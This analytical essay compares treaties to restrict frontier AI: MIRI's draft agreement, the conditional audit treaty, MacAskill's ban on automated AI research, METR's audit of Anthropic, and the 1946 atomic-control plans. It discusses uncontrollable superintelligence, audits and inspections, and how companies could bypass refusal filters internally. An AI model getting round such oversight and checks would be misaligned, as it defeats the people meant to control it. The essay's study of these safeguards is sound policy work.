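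The rules on research are the least developed part of the text, and one drafter has admitted that the team does not yet have good answers about the details. It is often unclear whether a better method for modelling proteins would also be a better method for training general AI, and researchers may not know until they try it on other problems.

The restrictions could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. American law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret even when private citizens work it out themselves. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing such information but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing algorithms would raise the same issue for far more people.

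### Inspection and enforcement

The coalition's Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only if both agree. When one party suspects another of cheating, the suspected party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, but no party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

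Because the council needs consensus, either founding member could apparently block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The earlier draft in If Anyone Builds It would have let a majority of the fifteen council members approve an inspection. The revised version relies more on the two governments checking each other directly. Each uses its intelligence services to run its own verification programme, and the technical body must pass on everything it learns. Whistleblowers are another source of information, and the parties must protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum.

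The treaty's last resort is "protective actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state may take such action on credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence, even in a country outside the agreement. It should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and it must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is gone. The council reviews the action afterwards, but it could not condemn a strike by the United States or China without that country's own vote.

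Parties promise not to treat a justified protective action as aggression, but the treaty cannot bind states that have not joined it. To justify action against those states, the drafters rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which they read as allowing pre-emptive action because of the speed and scale of the threat. A government whose data centre had just been bombed would be unlikely to accept that reading. The drafters argue that states would probably act this way whatever the treaty said, and that spelling out the conditions for such action deters violators and makes abuse less likely.

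### Rollout and withdrawal

The drafters describe one possible route to the agreement in six stages. First, the United States and China issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next, they set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and notify each other before very large training runs. In the third stage, they negotiate the limits and test ways of checking compliance. The agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. In the fifth, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous. It builds superintelligence only in the sixth stage, after solving those problems.

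This gradual approach resembles the history of arms control, and the early steps require little of governments. But the first two stages don't stop anyone from training larger models. When MIRI chose its thresholds in 2025, it imagined the agreement taking effect within one or two years, and it noted recent data suggesting that algorithms were improving much faster than threefold a year. Governments that spent several years on the first two stages would probably need lower thresholds than those in the draft.

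The agreement has no end date. A party may leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice and spend that time removing or disabling its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it may still face protective actions if it appears to be working towards superintelligence. The drafters acknowledge that these terms go further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. They concluded from North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty that a government may accept severe sanctions in order to leave.

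It's hard to see who could make the United States or China comply with such terms. The drafters mention several stronger options, such as remote switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. These would make withdrawal harder, but each government would have to give its main rival control over hardware that its own economy depends on.

### What states would keep or gain

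The agreement consists mainly of prohibitions, but it leaves states with some benefits. People may keep using models trained before it took effect, including those above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. This is probably its most valuable concession, since it preserves products that people already rely on. However, it does not require anyone to share those products with countries that lack them.

The concession also becomes riskier the longer governments wait, because every model finished before the agreement takes effect remains legal to run. The drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to help create superintelligence. They accept that once models can automate a substantial part of AI research, a treaty would have to control their use as well as their training, and they expect this to require more invasive inspection.

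A second benefit is access to AI chips. Only parties may own or operate large numbers of them, and chip sales between parties carry a presumption of approval. This could be a strong reason for a small country with no chip industry to join. But the benefit exists largely because the coalition would cut off everyone else, so a government might reasonably see the offer as a threat.

MIRI has since proposed more generous terms. New members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes, wealthier members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs, and former AI developers could get funded positions in safer research. But the articles of the agreement don't require any of this, or set amounts or deadlines for it. The earlier draft invited voluntary contributions towards safety research and beneficial uses of AI, but the current article on funding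 omits that invitation. Parties must support research on better ways to monitor chips, though this mainly serves the ban.

These clauses are therefore weak positive agreements. A party could comply without spending anything on AI for medicine or on making AI safer. This is a weakness even from the drafters' point of view, because they want the halt to last until researchers have solved the safety problem, but the agreement doesn't commit anyone to fund that work.

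### Objections and replies

Many researchers would object that the agreement stops harmless work. The drafters agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no alternative, because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more compute. They hope to keep the effects outside AI negligible. This seems optimistic for chips, because some processes used to make AI chips also make smartphone chips, and a ban on improving those processes would affect both.

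In a related criticism, some people who share the drafters' fears argue that safety researchers learn most from experiments on capable models, so a halt would slow the research needed to end it. They would prefer to keep developing AI slowly under strict control and use the resulting systems to help with safety research. The drafters consider this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem and more capable ones may already be too dangerous to trust. The disagreement depends largely on whether AI can be capable enough to help while still weak enough to control, which nobody has settled. The agreement's exception for safety evaluations could meet part of the criticism if the technical body applied it generously.

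The same critics complain that the agreement sets no clear conditions for ending the ban. The commentary suggests some, such as a record of several years in which researchers reliably solve safety problems, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to develop AI with due caution, but the treaty's articles do not include them. Under the articles, the council would have to agree to relax the rules, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in place indefinitely. The drafters prefer to leave the decision to people who will know more. That is sensible for the technical details, but a legislature asked to ratify the treaty would probably want to know what would end the ban. Critics also doubt that such a regime would survive for decades, and some report that it often broke down in their wargames.

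MIRI argues that countries that refuse to join would struggle to get the necessary hardware. US companies design most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential for producing them. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could therefore stop supplying non-members, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. The coalition could also ban imports of non-members' AI services and prohibit its own citizens from assisting them.

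This is a good answer for the first few years. It is weaker over decades, because scientists in those countries would not be bound by the research ban. MIRI accepts that better algorithms could eventually make up for their lack of chips, but expects this to take many years. At the historical rate of improvement, better algorithms cut the compute needed a hundredfold in a little over four years. A few isolated laboratories with little hardware would surely be slower, though MIRI warns that they might recruit researchers who leave the coalition's countries.

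Finally, there is no political will for such an agreement, as the drafters acknowledge. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade them. This is difficult to test, since any leader who declines can be said not to have understood. In September 2026, President Trump rejected global controls on AI, which suggests that even the first stage is some way off. More practically, the drafters list steps governments could take without a treaty, including locating AI chips, funding research on verification and setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials.

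### A treaty that pauses AI only when audits fail

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, also sets a compute threshold, but it requires developers that cross it to undergo audits of their models, information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes oversees the audits and can pause development if it finds the risks unacceptable. A company planning a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would thus have a chance of approval, whereas MIRI's agreement would forbid the run unless it qualified for an exception.

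Like the Seoul commitments, the treaty is conditional, so its threshold is not strictly a red line. That makes the treaty easier for governments to accept, since they give up nothing until somebody finds a problem, but it also makes the treaty dependent on the quality of the tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating AI is an immature science, in which a small change to the wording of a question can alter the result. The UK's AI safety institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Test results can also be ambiguous. A model that fails a biology exam probably can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, but a model that passes may not be able to either.

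The proposal includes audits of security and management as well as of the model, because auditors can check whether a company protects its models from theft, or interview its staff about how they handle risks, even when nobody fully understands the model. The institutes would also have to trust each other's results, because governments may allow only their own security-cleared auditors to examine the inner workings of a powerful system. An American institute might have to rely on a Chinese institute's report about a Chinese model, and vice versa.

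The choice between the two treaties depends mainly on which mistake seems worse. If auditors wrongly approve a dangerous model, the model will already exist by the time anyone notices the mistake, and MIRI fears that nobody will then be able to contain it. If a fixed limit is too low, then until the council agrees to raise it, people go without useful technology that might have been safe.

Some proposals combine red lines with positive agreements. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, one of those that Scholefield and colleagues review, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory would also research safety. Governments would still have to agree on who runs the laboratory and who can use what it builds.

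## Forbidding automated AI research while funding helpful AI

William MacAskill argues that earlier proposals for an international AI project, including his own, would block useful AI along with dangerous AI. Most would let only the project train models above some compute threshold, so companies could not train large models to predict famines or to design pathogens. His note for Forethought suggests that governments instead agree to stop companies from building AI that can automate AI research, leave most other AI alone, and fund the kinds that help people cope with rapid change. The note, which MacAskill describes as work in progress, appeared on 26 January 2026 with three companion pieces, according to Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*.

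### Why he singles out AI research

MacAskill considers AI research the most worrying thing an AI system could learn to do, because once AI can do all of the research, each improved system helps produce the next one sooner. He expects progress to become "super-exponential", with each doubling of ability taking less time than the one before.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that AI ability, on some agreed measure, doubles once a year. Ten doublings then take ten years. Now suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months, the second six, the third three, and so on:

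12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … ≈ 24 months for ten doublings

The last five doublings together take about three weeks. Slow experiments and scarce chips would limit real progress, but even a flatter curve would be hard for governments to follow.

MacAskill traces three dangers to it. Developers could move very quickly from systems they can easily control to a superintelligence they may not be able to. Other problems caused by rapid technological change would arrive together, with little time to deal with them. A small lead could also become decisive; in the example, a company three weeks behind at the end would face a rival whose system was 32 times as capable.

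He has since become less sure of the premise. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, one of the companion pieces, he gives more weight to the possibility that an explosion driven by better software alone would be "relatively muted". If so, AI research would still be a powerful capability, but there would be less reason to treat it differently from others, such as the ability to design pathogens.

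### The two-part test

MacAskill would give the international project a monopoly on training runs that both exceed a compute threshold and are meant to create AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research, engineering or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technology. Other developers could still do training runs that don't meet both conditions, subject to any paperwork the treaty requires.

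The note doesn't set the threshold, but a draft treaty in the companion piece puts it at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's upper limit, and lets the project change it later. At the price per operation that MIRI assumed, a run of that size would cost about a billion dollars. Very few companies can spend that much on one model, which is why MacAskill thinks close supervision is feasible. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve in a little over six years what takes 10²⁷ today. The project would have to keep lowering the threshold, and supervision would become harder as each reduction covered more companies.

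In the permission version of the rule, a company must apply to the project before any run above the threshold. The project grants permission if it trusts the company, and the company accepts oversight and promises not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. In the illegality version, companies don't apply for permission, but making the forbidden system is illegal.

The two versions treat accidents differently. Suppose a company trains a very large model for drug discovery and finds that it is also excellent at designing AI experiments. The company has arguably kept its word under the permission version, since it never tried to give the model that ability, but it may still have made an illegal system under the illegality version. The draft treaty uses permits but has overseers verify that the developer isn't giving the model the capability, which moves some of the risk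 of accidents back to the company.

Under either version, the project may build what it forbids others to build. The rule is therefore a red line only for companies and governments acting alone, and its value depends on whether the project can be trusted with the monopoly.

### Supervising a handful of companies

The project would audit a model's capabilities at regular intervals during training. An auditor might ask a saved copy of the half-trained model to speed up some training code or plan an experiment. MacAskill also suggests placing the project's supervisors on the company's staff. He thinks companies would have little reason to cheat, because they could still earn large profits from AI that cannot do AI research. He adds that whistleblowers or inspectors would probably expose cheating, and that the penalties could include prison or the loss of the right to train models.

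In the autumn of 2026 METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, did something similar to such an audit at the AI company Anthropic. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that staffing level, about a dozen people could review five companies continuously.

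METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. Its main estimate, based on a combined index of benchmarks, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. A regulator who watched only the size of training runs would therefore have missed the acceleration.

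METR's evidence does not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed MacAskill's line. The models were clearly helping with AI research. But METR also found that AI could not yet make major advances in the core work of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". A regulator could cite these findings to call this meaningful automation, and the company's lawyers could cite them to deny it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, raises the same problem by asking what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. He adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so the question is becoming more urgent.

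A numerical threshold can still be disputed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

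The conditions of access were also weaker than a treaty would need. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said this information could accelerate other AI developers. That concern would be even greater with inspectors from rival states, who could take home what they learned about how a company automates its research. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, which is the check that a positive agreement on safety spending would depend on.

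### How far the comparison with fraud goes

MacAskill's comparison with financial fraud, which the law forbids without defining exactly, is somewhat persuasive because companies tend to stay well within a vague legal limit when the penalty is severe. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on when technology bans succeed, Sandberg observes that businesses often avoid possible lawsuits and uncertain regulation. He concludes that bans affect research and commercialisation more than they affect the technologies themselves.

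But most businesses can operate without coming close to fraud. AI companies can't stay as far from automated AI research, since they use AI to write their own code and sell coding assistants. Staying well clear of the ban might require a company to give up one of its main products, which would make MacAskill's assurance that companies would still make large profits less convincing. Fraud also usually has a victim with a reason to complain, whereas the people endangered by a company secretly automating its research may not know about it, so enforcement depends on insiders.

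A more serious difference is that a country's financial system survives some fraud every year, but if MacAskill is right about the speed of automated research, one successful violation of a ban on it could give a company or state an overwhelming lead. A vague law may deter most offenders and still be too weak to prevent this.

Sandberg's review of past bans suggests mixed prospects for a ban on automated AI research. He finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, few people want it, or one authority makes the decisions. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply out of sight, incentives are strong and many parties are involved. A billion-dollar training run is large and visible, but many companies and governments want what it would produce. The knowledge gained from it also spreads easily. American export controls on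 encryption in the 1990s largely failed because people could easily move algorithms and code across borders.

### From Bostrom to a policy for AI

The positive half of MacAskill's proposal applies an older idea, differential development. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating machines could be fatal. He thought governments had more power over the order in which technologies arrive, and that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". Vaccines, for example, should come before new biological weapons.

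Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could advise on policy and help build defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now include it. Opinion about the main threat had changed, while the principle stayed the same. A treaty based on Bostrom's list in 2002 would have committed governments to accelerating a technology that many of them now want to restrain.

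Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. They point to low-emission energy as a case where governments have already favoured one technology to reduce the harm from another. Applying the principle elsewhere requires foreseeing a technology's effects and influencing when it arrives, which they find is sometimes possible. In their summary of the paper, they sort technologies by how they affect a risk. A safety technology modifies the dangerous one, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. A defensive technology reduces the danger without modifying its source. A substitute provides similar benefits with less risk.

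Most of the AI that MacAskill wants to fund is defensive in this sense. A forecasting system doesn't make another company's model any safer, but it may warn a government about what that model will soon be able to do. He lists five kinds:

- forecasting and strategic foresight, including which AI capabilities are about to arrive
- policy analysis, to show governments which responses they have and what each would do
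- ethical deliberation, on questions such as whether digital minds can have experiences that matter
- help with finding trades and treaties that leave both sides better off
- rapid education for officials and citizens who have to keep up

He calls these capabilities "artificial wisdom" and would like narrow superintelligence in each of them before more general or more dangerous systems appear.

They may not all be defensive. Nielsen shows how easily well-informed people disagree about such labels. A missile shield protects against attack, but it may also make a first strike more tempting, because its owner has less to fear from retaliation. Even vaccines can help an attacker who withholds them from the other side. AI that forecasts wars could similarly help a general decide when to start one. Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators from diverse backgrounds regularly reassess such judgements.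 A treaty could set up a panel of such evaluators to review the list every year or two.

### Paying for helpful AI

MacAskill says governments can get helpful AI by giving grants or subsidies, awarding prizes, making advance market commitments, or building the systems themselves through the international project. In an advance market commitment, buyers bind themselves to a price and a standard before the product exists.

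The purpose is to solve what economists call the hold-up problem. In an example with invented figures, a company could spend $300 million developing an AI system that predicts food shortages, and running it would cost $1 million per country per year. A hundred governments would like to use it for a year. Once the system exists, they know that the company has already spent the $300 million and would accept any price above its running costs, so they bargain it down to $1.5 million each. The company earns $50 million above its running costs and loses $250 million overall. Because the company can foresee this loss, it doesn't develop the system.

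Now suppose that the governments sign a contract beforehand. They will pay $5 million each, $500 million in all, for the first system that beats a panel of human experts on 200 questions set by an independent body. For a company with probability *p* of meeting the standard:

expected profit = *p* × 100 × ($5 million − $1 million) − $300 million

At an 80% chance of success, the company expects to make $20 million, so it has a reason to try. At 50%, it expects to lose $100 million, so the governments would have to raise the price above $7 million to interest it. If every company fails, the governments pay nothing, whereas with a grant they would have spent the $300 million even then.

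Advance market commitments have worked for vaccines. Donors committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for low-income countries. Ten years later, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, counted three vaccines, more than 150 million immunised children and an estimated 700,000 lives saved, though they do not claim that every one of those lives depended on the commitment. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, find that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is. The products on MacAskill's list are at different stages. AI forecasters already exist and need only improvement, while nobody knows what a finished system for ethical deliberation would look like.

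A commitment also needs a standard that the buyer can test. Some kinds of AI are easier to measure than others, which suggests a rough way to match each kind to a means of payment, though MacAskill does not do this himself.

| Kind of AI | What a buyer could measure | Payment that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Accuracy on questions whose answers become known later | Advance market commitment |
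| Education | How much randomly chosen learners gain | Advance market commitment |
| Negotiation | Whether both sides do better in trial negotiations | Prize |
| Policy analysis | Little, since nobody sees how the rejected policies would have turned out | Grant |
| Ethical deliberation | Almost nothing that people would agree on | Grant or direct building |

For types of helpful AI that a buyer can test, an advance commitment makes a positive agreement much firmer. A government that promises to develop a good forecasting system is obliged only to try. If it instead promises to pay for one that passes a test, it must pay when a system passes, and an auditor can check whether it did.

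Britain is already trying advance purchase commitments for AI hardware. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* includes a £150 million advance commitment to buy novel AI chips. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* describes a £100 million promise, modelled on the government's COVID vaccine purchases, that covers only chips meeting set performance standards. These commitments are meant to help British industry. Cheaper chips can run an automated AI researcher as easily as a medical model, so buying in advance steers AI towards safety only if the standards require something protective.

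### Four advantages and two risks

MacAskill claims that forbidding automated AI research while funding helpful AI has four advantages over a blanket ban. The most important is that helpful AI would leave people better prepared. Human thinking will not speed up much during an intelligence explosion, but officials with good forecasts and advice could keep making sensible decisions for longer. They would need to start using the systems early enough. A ministry that takes three years to approve new software will gain little from a forecasting system released one year before AI research is automated.

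He also expects industry to accept the plan more readily, since companies outside the project could continue advanced research and profit from it. Subsidies or shares in the project might leave some of them better off. This is plausible for a company that makes medical AI, but less so for the few leading companies, which would have to stop using their best models in their own research just as METR finds that doing so is beginning to help.

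Sharing the benefits would also weaken the motive to race, since countries outside the project could buy many advanced AI products. Governments tried a similar bargain with civilian nuclear technology, with mixed results.

Finally, a country should want its adversaries to have certain AI abilities. If the United States and a rival both have AI that finds mutually beneficial treaties, both gain from the treaties it finds. This isn't true of every item on his list, because a government may use excellent policy advice to oppress its people more effectively.

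MacAskill admits two main risks. The ban may not cover every sufficiently dangerous capability, and outsiders may be able to turn a permitted model into a forbidden one, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new material). A company could legally publish its model, and someone else could then add the missing ability for a small fraction of the original cost. MIRI's draft addresses this by also limiting post-training. MacAskill's note contains no such limit, though his draft treaty would require a special majority before the project could release its own models' weights. He accepts that these problems may be too difficult to solve, but thinks the benefits of helpful AI could be worth a little more danger.

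### One model, many abilities

A harder version of the coverage problem arises because the leading models are general. A developer usually trains a single model on a huge range of text and code, which makes it better at many tasks at once, including both forecasting and AI research. Forecasting a famine and running a machine-learning experiment both take statistics, programming, careful reading and the ability to notice a mistake.

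Data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, suggests that a single change in method raised several abilities at once. Progress has sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures Epoch examined: one for software tasks, one for mathematics, and one that combines many benchmarks. The apparent cause is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On these three measures, they improved about two to three times as fast as other models, after an initial jump. The evidence is indirect, because little can be inferred from it about skills such as negotiation or ethical judgement, and progress on the fourth measure did not clearly speed up.

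Developers have several imperfect ways to separate helpful abilities from the ability to do AI research. They can leave machine learning papers out of the training data, but a model that is good at mathematics and programming may work out much of what it missed. They can also train the model to refuse requests for help with AI research, or add a filter that blocks them. These measures may stop customers, but they do little to stop the company itself, which can switch the filter off for internal use. MacAskill is mainly worried about internal use. A developer could also build a narrow system, like a chess program, but it would probably give poor advice on broad questions such as economic policy.

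The two-part test is hard to apply if abilities can't be separated. A strict regulator would refuse every large general model because any of them might automate AI research, which would be close to the broad ban MacAskill wanted to avoid, but a lenient one would accept any developer who claimed to be building a forecaster.

Helpful abilities can be partly separated from the ability to automate AI research. A general model's abilities tend to rise together, but not equally, and developers choose which tasks to train it on. An auditor could check whether a company is training its model on thousands of exercises in chip design or in improving training code. A rule against such training would slow the automation of AI research without preventing it, which is enough for differential development if the helpful systems arrive in the time gained. Governments could also restrict the use of models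 in AI research, regardless of what the models can do. METR studied records of how Anthropic's staff used AI, so inspectors would have some evidence to check. But because this rule would restrict only use, any company or government with the model could break it overnight.

### What other proposals would give

Other paired proposals differ most in what they promise. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed three commitments for the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and use their control of the chip supply to keep outsiders from undercutting them. The sharing is aimed especially at countries that would otherwise gain little. MacAskill's note proposes funding particular kinds of AI, while *Chips for Peace* focuses more on who receives the benefits. O'Keefe's plan therefore gives a poor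 country a clearer reason to join, but does less to ensure that protective AI arrives first.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes forbidding AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The positive half of his proposal is for companies to build tool AI, which remains under human control and lacks at least one of the three. In Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, tool AI is a substitute, because it may offer much of what people want from AGI, such as new medicines, at less risk. Aguirre's approach also avoids part of the separation problem, since it does not require a model to be good at forecasting but bad at AI research. However, a programmer can often make a tool more autonomous by connecting it to software that keeps giving it the next instruction, so his limit would need enforcing too.

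In MacAskill's own plan for an international AGI project, countries would build AGI jointly. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments shared a satellite communications network from the 1960s. The founders would be the United States and eight allies, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which the chip industry depends on. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and all members would agree to the 10²⁷ FLOP rule. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would require two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block them alone but would need partners to pass them. To make it harder for one country to seize the model, the founders would divide the encrypted model between them, and each would have access to a switch that shuts down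 the data centres.

This plan is more specific than the others about what non-members get. A country is in "good standing" if it has verifiably not trained a model above the threshold without permission and has not attacked a member. Such a country may buy access to the project's models and receives a share of the profits, and members promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. MacAskill reserves 10% of the equity for these countries, half divided equally and half by population. With a hypothetical profit of $1 trillion and 190 qualifying countries, a country with 1% of the world's people would receive about $760 million. A country that broke the rules would lose this money and all AI-related trade.

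Proposals for benefit sharing vary in how much power they transfer along with the benefits. Money is the safest thing to share, because a government can spend it on hospitals without learning anything about AI. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, in which AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. Access to models is more useful to a country that wants its own AI services, and the supplier can withdraw it if the country breaks its promises. Chips are even more useful to a government that fears depending on a supplier, but they are hard to take back, and a country with enough of them could train the systems it had agreed not to build.

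## The 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy

Modern plans for a joint AI project have a precedent from 1946, when the United States proposed that an international body own the world's uranium and run its atomic plants. The Soviet Union responded by proposing a simple ban on atomic weapons. In January of that year, the United Nations had created a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to eliminate the weapons while keeping the technology's peaceful uses. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had been rushing to build its own since the previous August.

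### Why inspectors would not be enough

The American proposal began with five consultants who advised a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. They were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and four senior managers from industry and public utilities. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, started by studying how inspectors might enforce a ban on atomic weapons, and concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not enforce one. Their report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal.

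The basic difficulty was dual use. A uranium mine or a reactor operates in much the same way whether the final product is electricity or a bomb. If governments were allowed to run such plants for peaceful purposes only, inspectors would have to find out what each government meant to do with the product. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium suitable for bombs, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this monitoring as obnoxious as anyone else would.

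The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also expressed doubt that good people would become inspectors, because looking for evidence of bad faith is dreary work. It compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads. An inspectorate that did no research of its own would soon fall behind, because nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on an unfamiliar principle. Each government would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

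### Ownership in place of inspection

The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do the less dangerous work under licence.

The main advantage was a clear warning of violations, which the consultants called a "red light". If only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine breaks the treaty, whatever their reason, and nobody has to prove that they intend to build bombs. The authority would still inspect, but mostly in the course of other work. Its geologists would learn where an illegal mine might be while surveying the world for uranium, and its engineers would see what was happening at licensed reactors when they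 visited to give technical advice. If the authority suspected a violation at a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court of Justice, which could ask the host country to let the authority in.

The plan paired a prohibition with a positive agreement that would help to enforce it. The consultants expected that developing atomic power and medical materials would attract capable scientists, who could then recognise a new route to a bomb.

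The consultants admitted that the authority could not defend its plants against a powerful host country. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs and need not be at a disadvantage.

### Dangerous work and denatured fuel

The consultants classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 from it, and turning that into a weapon. Mining counted as dangerous, even though a mine alone cannot produce a bomb. Using radioactive tracers in medicine was clearly safe, and so were small research reactors. The consultants expected the boundary to move as knowledge advanced, and gave the authority the task of re-examining it.

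Large power reactors were a borderline case. Barnard and colleagues would have licensed them only if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which is uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with another isotope (a form of the same element with a different atomic weight) that makes it unsuitable for explosives but still usable for generating power. They estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one such reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. However, only dangerous plants could produce the fuel, and they would have to generate about as much power as the safe reactors they supplied. The authority would own the dangerous plants, and therefore about half of the world's atomic power.

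Many people saw denaturing as a technical solution. In April, a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), carried a correction from twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer. They explained that a country could remove the denaturant with smaller plants like the wartime ones at Oak Ridge. Building and using these would probably take one to three years, but a country that already had them could produce bombs within months. For some explosives, the denaturant would only make the bomb weaker. Denaturing therefore guaranteed a long warning only if the authority could be sure that nobody had a hidden separation plant. Ruling out hidden plants was the kind of inspection problem that the plan was supposed to reduce.

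Other technical assumptions fared better. The consultants thought nobody would achieve large-scale nuclear fusion on earth in the foreseeable future. The United States exploded a fusion device six years later, but the device needed an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, so control of uranium would have covered it too. The consultants also warned that enrichment plants might not always have to be as big as Oak Ridge, and gas centrifuges later made much smaller plants practical.

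### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to earlier presidents, to present the American plan to the UN commission. In his speech of 14 June, Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, kept the authority, its control of dangerous work and its licences. His main addition was punishment. States would agree in advance on penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb
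- possessing or separating material suitable for one
- seizing the authority's property or a plant it had licensed
- wilfully interfering with its work
- running a dangerous project without its licence

Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto sanctions. Baruch wanted no veto to protect a state that broke this agreement, because sanctions would have to come quickly. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

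This clause may not have achieved much. Punishing the United States or the Soviet Union could have meant a war between great powers, and a majority vote would not have made such a war easier to win. The consultants had relied more on early warning, after which other countries could respond alone or together.

### Gromyko's alternative

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, presented a much shorter proposal. Under the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), states would promise never to use atomic weapons, to stop making and storing them, and to destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would also have six months to pass laws punishing violators severely. The ban was a red line in the strict sense, but the draft created no international inspectorate.

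According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a committee in July that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He thought only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he defended his order of steps by arguing that states must decide what control is for before setting it up, and that its only purpose could be to enforce a ban. When critics said a government might break the ban, he replied that the same was true of any treaty.

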